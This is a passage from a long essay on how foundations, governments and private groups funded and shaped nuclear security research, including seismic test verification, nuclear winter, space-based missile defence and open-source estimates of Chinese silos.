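Under Ruth Adams, a former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the programme's 655 recipients got an average of about $200,000. Adams brought in anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars, who had not usually worked on security. The obituary *Peace advocate Ruth Salzman Adams dies at 81* (Woo) credits her with sponsoring scholars who proposed alternatives to Cold War orthodoxies. Like Bundy, Adams influenced the agenda by choosing people, but she used that power to let in more kinds of people. Perspective filtering can therefore widen a field as well as narrow it. These are friendly sources, though, and they do not give the share of the money that went to critics of deterrence.

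According to Evangelista, private support for university research on security fell sharply after the Cold War as Ford moved on to other causes. MacArthur kept funding research on international security until 2005, but it added sustainability, migration and refugees to the programme, and it ended its general support for Cornell's peace researchers after about 25 years.

Records from the foundations complicate this account. Benedict (2004) wrote that Ford increased its funding for grassroots advocacy and policy analysis on peace and security in the mid-1990s. If so, Ford may have moved money from universities to campaigners and think tanks, which professors would have seen as a withdrawal. Benedict dated the worst loss to 2000, when the W. Alton Jones Foundation left the field. It had supplied $10 million to $12 million of the roughly $40 million a year that private donors spent. A new organisation,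 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, brought in more money than that from 2001, but it often spent the money on removing dangerous material, and American policy groups got less than they had expected.

The size of the decline also depends on what counts as security. Pasic's *Foundations in Security*, a survey for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in the late 1990s, cited an analyst who had found that grants for peace and security fell while total foundation giving rose. But Pasic doubted that anyone could say how far new subjects had made up for the loss, since foundations now counted environmental damage, refugees and human rights as security problems. A conservative critique, Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World*, counted broadly, listing programmes at MacArthur, Carnegie and W. Alton Jones that together spent $54.6 million in a year, more than Benedict's estimate for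 the entire field. It complained that these programmes rejected American national security in favour of "global security". A scholar of nuclear deterrence could have made a similar complaint for a different reason, since a foundation could keep its security budget but stop funding work on nuclear weapons.

Benedict, who was then running a large foundation's grants, also saw more foundations demanding measurable results and funding projects of one to three years instead of general operating support. Grantees' staff then spent more time writing proposals, and in Benedict's view an organisation that depended on such grants could end up "hollowed out".

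Interest returned in the 2000s, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, later, a brief revival of the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons. Four prominent former American officials, including Henry Kissinger, endorsed a world without nuclear weapons in 2007, and President Obama soon adopted the goal. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2010), foundations spent $257 million on peace and security in 2008 and 2009 combined, and weapons, mainly nuclear ones, were the largest subject. Two foundations supplied more than a third of the total. Researchers whose ideas neither foundation liked could still apply elsewhere, but few other funders had comparable budgets.

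### An application to study disarmament

Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher ran a project on how the world might eliminate nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Corporation paid for its first stage through a grant to Kelleher, and they organised a course in Italy and published a book, *Getting to Zero*, in 2011. In 2015 they asked the MacArthur Foundation for money to continue. By Evangelista's account, the staff told them to change the subject from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". They did, and MacArthur funded the project.

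Analysts who study low numbers of nuclear weapons assume that countries will keep some and go on relying on deterrence. Their main problem is that a small arsenal is easier to destroy in a surprise attack, so they look for ways to protect the last few dozen or few hundred warheads. Research on disarmament has to address how inspectors could find a hidden bomb, what would happen if a country cheated, and how countries would protect themselves without nuclear threats. Little of the research on protecting small arsenals would help answer these questions.

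MacArthur chose the question but, as far as Evangelista reports, left the researchers free to reach and publish their own conclusions. He infers that the foundation "apparently could not imagine a world without nuclear weapons". He cites the project's summary report but no letter from MacArthur, so the foundation staff's reasons remain unknown. Hopes for disarmament had faded by 2015, and the staff may have thought that a study of small arsenals was more likely to be useful. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of deterrence, had argued in 2009 that a world without nuclear weapons might be less stable than one with them.

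Even the innocent explanation is awkward for defenders of private funding because, under the discovery argument, foundations should support ideas that officials no longer find useful. Carnegie's earlier grant is evidence for pluralism, since Carnegie funded a question that another foundation wouldn't. But the grant didn't cover the 2015 stage, and the researchers accepted MacArthur's subject. Although this is what Craig and Ruzicka's theory predicts, a single case cannot establish their claim that funders protect the existing nuclear order.

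MacArthur continued to fund research on nuclear weapons, giving about $20.4 million to Harvard's Managing the Atom Project between 1987 and 2021. Evangelista describes the project as working mainly within Cold War theories of deterrence. The foundation had hired young scholars in the 1980s to ask rude questions, but by 2015 it wanted to soften the question that some experienced scholars were using its grants to study.

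### Conservative donors

Most of the large foundations in the field leaned left, but the Smith Richardson Foundation was conservative. It paid for Evangelista's research on Russia's wars in Chechnya, which became a book in 2002. Its programme officer, Nadia Schadlow, asked him not to acknowledge the support. He had already acknowledged it in a magazine article before he learned of the rule, but he left the foundation out of the book. He jokes that the support may have been "a kind of secret research funding", but gives no reason for the request.

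He reports no pressure on his choice of subject, his findings or his right to publish. But the request made all of these harder for readers to judge, because they can't compare a book's conclusions with its donor's preferences without knowing who the donor was. The request is also odd because a liberal professor's critical book about Russia would have been good evidence that Smith Richardson funded people across political lines. Pasic found that such funding was common. He placed MacArthur and Ford at the "global security" end of the field and Smith Richardson at the "national security" end, but many scholars had received money from both ends.

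Koch money caused more argument. Charles Koch and his brother David made their fortune largely in oil and other extractive industries. As libertarians, they disliked foreign wars partly because wars make governments bigger. Evangelista estimates that their foundations spent about $25 million on university centres for international security between 2015 and 2019. He writes that this was more than the Pentagon gave through its Minerva programme, but by his own figures of $15 million to $20 million a year, Minerva would have spent at least three times as much over those five years.

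The Koch foundation approached Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, because it admired her work on the cost of American military spending. She offered to use the connection to get a grant for the peace studies institute, which is now named after Judith Reppy. Reppy said, in effect, "over my dead body", and quoted the institute's founder, Franklin Long, on the proverb that those who lie down with dogs get up with fleas. Long would accept money from fortunes made by harming society or the environment only after the people who made them had died, and both Koch brothers were still alive. The institute's steering committee agreed to refuse.

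Long's rule makes some sense, because a dead founder can't intervene. Even a living heir may lose control, as Henry Ford II did. He left the Ford Foundation's board because he thought it was funding programmes that did not appreciate American capitalism, and the foundation endowed the Harvard centre soon afterwards. However, the rule is a poor guide to a donor's influence, because trustees and staff can steer research without a founder, as MacArthur's staff did when they changed Reppy's own project decades after the foundation's creation.

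The committee also had practical worries. The Charles Koch Foundation had a reputation for attaching political conditions to gifts, and members had heard that its representatives attended seminars at places it funded. Some members thought such visits would be interference, while others thought the representatives might learn something from them.

Harvard and MIT accepted a joint Koch grant of $3.7 million in 2017. When Evangelista asked Miller whether he had any moral qualms, Miller replied that if Harvard's scholars refused, the money would go to others who might be less competent or less scrupulous. This is a reasonable defense of one grant, but any institution could use it to justify taking money from any donor. Evangelista reports no case in which Koch altered a finding at either university. Koch had little need to do so because the leading scholars had argued for restraint for years,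 as Parmar and Yin conceded.

By refusing the grant, the Cornell institute gained more control over its reputation but had less money for research. Koch money still reached Cornell, where Kreps acknowledged Koch support for the fieldwork behind her 2018 book. A technology institute she runs there has since attracted about $3 million from the Defense Department.

### The Pentagon's alternative

The Defense Department launched Minerva in 2008, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Anthropologists objected at once, because they thought secret CIA money had damaged their profession during the Cold War. Academics had long worried about the source of their funding. In a letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, Bundy described a researcher who wanted to escape the "taint" of Defense Department funds. Bundy had warned him that militants on the left and the right would think no better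 of Ford money. The researcher agreed, but said the difference could be decisive with his "more sober colleagues".

Minerva's grants were tiny by military standards but huge for social science, and some assistant professors received more than $1 million for one project. Evangelista thinks the programme probably distorted researchers' priorities, though he offers no comparison of what they studied before and after.

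His best example is more favourable to the Pentagon than this suggests. Jason Lyall, a political scientist, received declassified records of air strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq and used them to study how bombing affected insurgent violence and civilian attitudes, down to the level of villages. Work at that level would have been very hard to do from open sources. Lyall found that insurgent attacks became more frequent and more deadly around bombed places. These results were bad for the sponsor, but he was free to report them and presented them to senior audiences in the United States and abroad.

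After one talk, some listeners excitedly told Lyall that because insurgents responded at such predictable times and places, the Air Force could use his analysis to find and bomb them. They offered him wider access to nearly current data if he would run the analysis in almost real time, but he declined. The offer did not threaten his conclusions, but accepting it would have changed his question from whether bombing works to where to bomb next.

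Lyall's access to data was also fragile. In 2010 WikiLeaks published secret military documents, and the Pentagon banned its employees and grantees from using them or even reading newspapers that had printed some of them. He was then negotiating for air strike records, and the Pentagon froze his authorisation for nearly a year, until the Air Force office that sponsored his grant intervened. A scholar funded by a foundation could have read the newspapers, but would have had no sponsor inside the Air Force to get the records released.

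The Pentagon raised Minerva's grants to $46.8 million in 2024, the year before it shut the programme. When Ford stopped funding arms control, it left Cornell with an endowment, although the university neglected its part of the agreement. Minerva gave researchers project grants, which left them no endowment to draw on after the programme closed. Many of the programme's web pages also went offline, so historians who want to know what it funded now have to look for copies in the Internet Archive.

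## Technical research done outside government

Much of the research that the Ford and MacArthur foundations supported needed little more than a library and well-informed colleagues. Measuring a nuclear explosion or finding another country's missiles takes instruments, and governments own most of the best ones. Private organizations have still done such work, sometimes because officials refused to do it or already knew the answer and kept it secret.

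### Measuring Soviet nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they were keeping to it. During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, argue that officials who wanted to keep testing exaggerated the uncertainty of the measurements. Neither man was neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that put seismometers near the Soviet test site, and van der Vink worked for IRIS, a university consortium that later ran stations in the Soviet Union. But anyone can check their technical case against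 published formulas.

A distant seismometer records how far the ground moves, so seismologists have to work out the energy of the bomb in two steps. They take the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P wave, the compression wave that usually arrives first, and divide it by the time the wave takes to complete a cycle. The logarithm of that ratio, plus a correction for distance, gives the explosion's magnitude, which they average over many stations. They then convert magnitude into yield with a formula based on earlier explosions of known size:

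m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

The US government kept its own constants secret. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives published values for hard rock at the American test site in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet site. The table applies both sets of values to an explosion of magnitude 6.1.

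| | Nevada | Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| b | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| (6.1 − a) / b | 2.69 | 2.20 |
| Yield | about 490 kilotons | about 160 kilotons |

The explosion's estimated yield is more than three times the legal limit with the Nevada constants, but with those for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, it is so close to the limit that measurement error could explain the difference. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the wave's energy, while the colder rock beneath Kazakhstan lets it through. American officials had known about this kind of problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

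In 1977 a panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed unanimously that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. Applying half of the correction implied by the published constants gives a yield of about 280 kilotons for the explosion in the table, so the panel's caution made a test near the limit look like a serious breach.

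The administration also described random error misleadingly. Officials said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. They told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or below, and that a country trying to cheat could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low. Seismologists could also reduce random error, though not errors from wrong assumptions about the rock, by combining estimates from different types of wave. Two independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give 1.5.

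### A private agreement with Moscow

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), wanted to put seismometers around the US and Soviet nuclear test sites. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he says he first thought of monitoring Nevada alone, but realised that nobody would fund a project that seemed to favour the Soviet Union. Through unofficial "Track 2" talks he reached Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the academy and NRDC signed an agreement on 28 May 1986.

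Velikhov wanted the Americans back within about a month. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) put the money raised in the first three weeks at about $1 million. In an interview almost forty years later, Cochran recalled leaving one meeting of funders in New York with $500,000 from each of three foundations. The two figures differ somewhat, but in either case the donors moved much faster than a normal grant cycle allows. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

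The first station began work on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. The scientists started with portable instruments on the surface, then had the Soviets drill holes 70 to 100 metres deep, where more sensitive seismometers would pick up less noise. *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), a Soviet decision also dated 9 July, shows that the government backed the agreement. But Cochran recalls that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed.

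The Soviet military insisted on shutting down the stations during Soviet nuclear tests, so the team could not record the explosions that the two governments were arguing about. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, an officer flew to each station a few days before a test and turned it off. The stations were off about half the time that spring, partly because it took so long to get the team back to restart them.

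The team could still help measure how the rock affected seismic signals. A P wave loses about as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction. The team could therefore record American tests in Kazakhstan and compare the signals with those at well-calibrated stations elsewhere. An unusually strong signal would mean the rock near the Soviet site absorbed little energy. Earthquakes recorded at both test sites gave a rougher check. In September 1987 the two teams also set off chemical explosions of 9 to 20 tons to test how well the network detected small blasts. By then, Cochran had reported that early results were consistent with Soviet compliance with the treaty.

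The American government was divided. The State Department neither endorsed nor opposed Cochran's first trip, and NRDC reported "quiet encouragement" from some officials, but Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project publicly. When Soviet seismologists asked to visit the planned stations around Nevada, the administration said they must first watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred way of measuring yield. CORRTEX estimates yield from how quickly the shock wave crushes and shortens a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The seismologists had no expertise in this method, and the Soviet government refused to let them take part.

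NRDC credited the project with helping to persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The Soviet Union had already observed a testing moratorium for a year by then, so the project was probably not the only reason for the vote. Negotiators dropped the measure before it became law.

### What the stations proved

The United States could have put seismometers in the Soviet Union earlier. According to van der Vink and Paine, American negotiators proposed a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1979, and the Soviets agreed. Washington then withheld the equipment because of export controls imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations, but the White House refused. That year a Pentagon official told the Senate that seismologists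 had "no hard data" for their estimates of Soviet yields.

State scientists worked out most of the error in those estimates, so private donors should not be credited with discovering it. Evernden and Marsh (1987), who worked for the Geological Survey and a government laboratory, explained the difference between the test sites in *Physics Today*, writing in their own names. Ringdal and Hokland (1987), in *Magnitudes of Large Semipalatinsk Explosions using P Coda and Lg Measurements*, estimated the magnitudes of Soviet explosions from a state-funded array in Norway. Researchers at the Livermore weapons laboratory had also found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the limit, but the administration kept making the accusation. The private project showed that Moscow would let Americans run instruments near its test site, which weakened a long-standing objection to a test ban.

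Later evidence supported the seismologists. In 1988 the two governments held a joint experiment in which CORRTEX measured an American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated it at 140. The CORRTEX figure was within the method's normal error of the limit, but so were the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations. In 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and wrote only that past evidence "suggested" some tests had been too large. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) found that a newer formula fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s very well.

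The government eventually paid for the work it had resisted. In 1988, IRIS and the Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet academy to build a larger network. Cochran says that Paine, then on Senator Edward Kennedy's staff, drafted the law that moved the original project to Air Force funding. By 1996, when countries began signing a complete test ban, the US National Science Foundation was promoting IRIS's stations as a way to help detect secret tests (NSF, 1996).

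NRDC had wanted a test ban from the start, and its first stated objective was to "demonstrate" that verification was no obstacle to one. One of the project's seismologists told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he wanted to distance himself from NRDC's politics and suspected the Soviets of having motives besides science. His data would also have been useful to opponents of the ban, which is a better safeguard against bias than his good intentions.

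Cochran also accepted findings that embarrassed his Soviet hosts. In 1987 Velikhov took him and three congressmen to a radar station near Krasnoyarsk that the Pentagon said broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The visitors measured the distance between its receivers and concluded that its wavelength was too long for guiding a battle against incoming missiles, which was the use the Pentagon feared. But Cochran agreed that the station's location broke the treaty.

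Two years later Cochran and Velikhov tested whether radiation detectors could find nuclear warheads on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. A Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector did best, though its crew could not necessarily count the warheads. Cochran says he already knew that nobody could verify a ban on warheads at sea, but saw a chance to do the experiments. He had learned from the seismic project that a demonstration could reach the front page when a scholarly paper would not. Publicity is a sound reason for a campaigner to choose an experiment, but not necessarily for a scientist.

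### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities and other targets blocked sunlight. To predict it, researchers estimate how many weapons would explode and where, how much would burn, how much smoke the fires would make, how high it would rise and how it would spread. Height matters a great deal because rain soon washes out smoke near the ground, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.

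In 1982, Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, and John Birks drew attention to the smoke that fires in a nuclear war would produce. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first calculation of its effect on temperature in *Science* in December 1983. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes the calculation's main scenario, a war with a total yield of 5,000 megatons. Temperatures on land would fall to about minus 20 degrees Celsius after about a month and stay below average for 300 days. Critics objected that the model had only one dimension, height, and poorly represented the rain that washes smoke from the air.

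Private money helped bring the idea of nuclear winter to the public. A hostile account, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), says that the president of the Audubon Society, a conservation group, sent the 1982 article to Robert Scrivner of the Rockefeller Family Fund, who then brought together a group of foundations. But people on government salaries did much of the science. Three of the five scientists who wrote the 1983 paper worked at a NASA research centre. NCAR's *Aftermath of Nuclear War* (1983), a press notice from a federally funded American atmospheric research centre, said that the centre's own scientists also expected drastic effects on climate.

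Sagan announced the findings in the popular press in October, two months before the *Science* paper appeared, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an attack on the publicity campaign, accused the scientists of behaving in a way "destructive of the goals of honest inquiry". However, Sagan (1983) wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that they had presented the work for review to almost 100 scientists in April. The same article called for cutting the world's arsenals below the number of warheads that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put at between 500 and 2,000. This gave opponents of disarmament a political reason to doubt the climate model and supporters one to believe it.

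NATO officials, rather than donors, filtered perspectives on nuclear winter by trying to keep the subject out of the alliance's science programme. *The Frosty Diplomacy of Nuclear Winter* (Turchetti, 2022) describes how the physicist Robert Chabbal secretly blocked Crutzen's plan to bring it in, because he worried about the effect on NATO's policy of nuclear deterrence. NATO supported competing research that made the environmental effects of nuclear war look milder, and later removed nuclear winter from the studies it sponsored.

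Unlike NATO, the American government paid for much of the research that followed, through the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and even the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon. Congress held hearings and ordered the defence secretary to report on the implications, but the government did not change its policy in response to the research. The secretary's department replied in 1985 that the findings strengthened the case for existing policy, since they gave another reason to deter war.

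By 1994 publication had almost stopped. Scouras and colleagues, who work at a university laboratory with close ties to the US military, attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to the mixing of science and politics and the lack of practical remedies. They count no comprehensive study from then until 2007. Reich's discovery argument suggests that foundations would fund research during such a lull, because thousands of warheads remained and the science was unsettled. If any did, their funding did not produce a comprehensive study in that period.

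Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Brian Toon and colleagues calculated that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet. A later study by several of the same scientists put the cooling at about 1.1 degrees in the first year and 1.6 degrees after five. In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the same war with the same climate model but found no nuclear winter, because its simulated fires lifted much less smoke into the stratosphere. Robock and Toon replied that the team had modelled the wrong sort of fire for a dense South Asian city.

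Livermore and Los Alamos are weapons laboratories in the same department, but their results differed. Livermore repeated the exercise and found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, though a shorter one than Robock's group had. Both laboratories were able to publish their findings.

The main dispute is over how much fuel would burn and how high the smoke would go. Coefficient Giving gave Robock and Toon a grant, and Scouras and colleagues list the resulting papers on oceans, fisheries, harvests and the economy. Governments had paid little attention to these subjects. The papers' findings are very important if the smoke estimates they start from are right, but other scientists dispute those estimates. Settling the dispute would require studies of urban fires and surveys of what would burn at likely targets. Scouras and colleagues want the Pentagon to help choose the scenarios.

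The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review that Congress ordered in 2021. It examines each stage from explosion to food supply in four scenarios, the smallest of which is a single detonation. The committee found major uncertainties at every stage and recommended that federal agencies support systematic comparisons of the models. It left out radioactive fallout because Congress had asked only about "non-fallout atmospheric effects", according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025).

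The National Academies studied the environmental effects of nuclear war under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA maintains American warheads, so it had a stake in the findings, and one piece of advice might have suited it. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said at the launch that researchers should focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. This is weak evidence of influence, because planners also need to know about small wars and critics had complained about worst-case scenarios since the 1980s.

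In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. Three nuclear-armed countries, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, voted against it. The panel is due to report in 2027. Private donors are also funding new models of the effects of war. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists one such project, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for $491,000.

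Some scientists may hesitate for moral reasons to study wars too small to cause a nuclear winter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter why study it now* (2026) asked whether such work is acceptable. A planner could read such a study as a guide to how many weapons are safe to use. But if researchers outside government avoid the subject for that reason, planners will still study it, probably in secret.

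### Missile defence in space

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, included research on lasers in orbit that would destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. The Pentagon had the best data on lasers and missiles, but it was running the programme. Physicists outside the Pentagon could test the idea with published figures and geometry.

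A laser satellite in low orbit spends most of its time out of range of the Soviet missile fields. Suppose its laser can destroy a missile 3,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about 5.5% of the Earth's surface, so a defender with evenly spread satellites needs about 18 to keep one in range. Suppose also that 1,000 missiles launch together, their engines burn for three minutes, and a laser needs two seconds to destroy each one. Each laser can then destroy 90 missiles, so the defender needs about 11 lasers in range, or about 200 satellites in orbit. That number doubles if the missiles burn for only ninety seconds, and falls if the satellites use orbits that spend more time over the missile fields.

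With so many assumptions, honest experts could reach very different totals. In 1984 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that relies on private donations, published a study by a panel that included the Cornell physicists Hans Bethe and Kurt Gottfried. Its first estimate was 2,400 satellites. After scientists who supported the programme criticised the calculation, the group reduced the estimate to 800 and later lowered it again. The error favoured the group's position, which is a reason to distrust the group, but publishing the study also allowed its opponents to find the mistake.

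The American Physical Society, a professional body for physicists, did a more thorough study. Its panel included scientists from industry and government laboratories and had access to secret information. In 1987 the panel concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research to learn whether lasers and particle beams could work as missile defences. The Pentagon's missile defence office called this unduly pessimistic.

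The programme's supporters could also point to small rockets that destroy a target by hitting it, which the Physical Society's verdict on beams did not cover. In a talk given the same month that Cochran accepted a prize for the seismic project, Gerold Yonas, the programme's former chief scientist, said the greatest progress had been with these rockets. He described the programme as research to prepare for a later decision.

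A legislature with its own experts can do some of the research that private donors fund. In 1984 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a very sceptical paper on space weapons by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, and the office refused. But Congress closed the office in 1995 and has since relied more on outsiders for this kind of advice.

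At Cornell, where MacArthur supported the peace researchers, some physicists went beyond technical criticism and, as Evangelista recounts, organised a boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative with colleagues at the University of Illinois. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top twenty departments had pledged not to work on it. They were giving up research money on principle, which made it hard to call them self-interested. But the boycott also meant the Pentagon's research would attract fewer sceptics, the people most likely to tell officials that something did not work.

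The United States never put a laser defence into orbit, and in 1993 the Clinton administration shifted the effort towards defending against shorter-range missiles. This fits the critics' forecast, although the Soviet collapse had also removed much of the reason to build a laser defence. In 2025 President Trump revived the idea of space-based interceptors, so the arguments about how many satellites a defence needs are useful again.

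### Counting other countries' weapons

Governments know how many nuclear weapons they own and have good estimates of their rivals' numbers, but they publish little of this information. In the early 1980s, Cochran and William Arkin, a military analyst, set out with Ford Foundation funding to collect what was publicly known about the American arsenal in the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*. McGeorge Bundy praised the book in *The New York Times Book Review*. Cochran says the review established the book's reputation and brought in more money, but Bundy was a former president of the Ford Foundation and so not a detached reviewer.

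Much of this work consists of patiently comparing documents. Cochran, for example, used a graph in a paper by Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, to estimate how many tests the United States had carried out in secret, even though Kidder had made the graph less accurate to protect secrets. Arkin and Robert Norris of NRDC later began the *Nuclear Notebook*, a regular series of estimates of nuclear arsenals in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, a group that veterans of the wartime bomb project founded in 1945, have since taken it over, with support from MacArthur, Carnegie and Ploughshares among others. When the US government disclosed in 2010 that it had 5,113 warheads in its stockpile, their estimate proved very close.

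China publishes no such figure, so analysts have to start with what satellites can see. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, announced that they had found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the Gansu desert, though some Chinese commentators said the site was a wind farm. Eveleth had searched commercial satellite images for the inflatable domes that Chinese crews had already used to hide silo construction at a training site. The domes stood in a grid about three kilometres apart, too far for one warhead to destroy two silos.

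In July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second missile silo field near Hami, in Xinjiang. Researchers at a US Air Force institute identified a third in August, also from commercial images. American intelligence agencies had almost certainly seen all three already. US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, responded to the second discovery by saying that the public was discovering what the command had been warning about all along.

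The silo research was an awkward success for Ploughshares, which wanted a smaller American nuclear budget, because an analyst it supported had helped to publicise the best argument for a bigger one. The research therefore passes the test for independent conclusions.

Analysts cannot work out how many warheads China has from the number of silos alone. Filling 320 silos would take 320 warheads if each missile carried one, and 960 if each carried three. China could also leave many silos empty to make an attacker waste weapons. Analysts therefore check their estimates against the amount of plutonium and enriched uranium that China could have made, and against official American statements. The Pentagon later confirmed the three silo fields, and estimated in 2025 that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos and had a little over 600 warheads. Private estimates of the stockpile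 were also about 600, but they are not fully independent because analysts use the Pentagon's figures as one of their guides. A new project, with $473,500 from the Carnegie Corporation of New York and other donors, will attempt another open-source estimate.

Outside analysts also depend on companies for satellite images. The US government is one of those companies' largest customers, and it licenses American satellite operators and can restrict what they sell. Analysts who have foundation money to buy images may therefore still lose access to them.

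## Private organisations in nuclear diplomacy and legislation

Private seismologists and satellite analysts gave officials better information. Private organisations have also tried to influence what officials decide by supplying ideas, keeping rival states in contact, paying for things a government could not, and campaigning.

A government that does what a foundation wanted may have planned to do it anyway. To test a claim of influence, a historian has to ask what the government would have done without the foundation, who else was pushing for the same policy, and what officials wrote at the time. A Wilson Center publication calls the evidence that foundations succeed in spreading their ideas "often fragmentary". Foundations also have more reason to publicise successful grants than unsuccessful ones.

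### Pugwash and the limits on missile defence

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning of nuclear war and calling for an end to the arms race. Two years later, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the threat. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. In a 2022 case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rani found that Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to talk about nuclear policy at the time.

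Eaton's open friendliness towards Moscow, which awarded him its Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, soon became a problem for the Americans. The historian Carola Sachse describes how senior American scientists tried to dissociate themselves from him, in a conflict that peaked that summer. The conferences survived the break with Eaton, their first donor, and still run today.

The idea of a smaller Soviet-American study group came up at the Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had attended the first Pugwash meeting, led the American side with money from the Ford Foundation. The physicist Richard Garwin, another member, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group met in the Presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, among other places.

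The Americans wanted to persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous. A country facing such a defence could build more warheads to overwhelm it, which would speed up the arms race. Defences could also make a first strike more tempting. If two rivals each had 1,000 warheads and a defence that could stop 200, neither defence would help much against all 1,000. But a country that struck first and destroyed 800 of its rival's warheads could stop the remaining 200. In a crisis, both countries would therefore have a reason to attack first.

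This argument was unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists, whose military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. In 1964, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel, American scientists proposed a treaty to limit missile defences. The best evidence that the talks changed anyone's mind concerns the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, who was deeply sceptical that January but more sympathetic later in the year. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between.

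The argument's path from the scientists to the Soviet leadership is much harder to trace. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits, a Soviet military official opposed them, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

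Soviet leaders had also heard the argument from American officials. At a summit in June 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Kosygin's reaction suggests that the scientists had not yet persuaded the Soviet leadership. By the time of the treaty, Soviet leaders also wanted an agreement with Washington, and they may have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case they gave up very little by signing.

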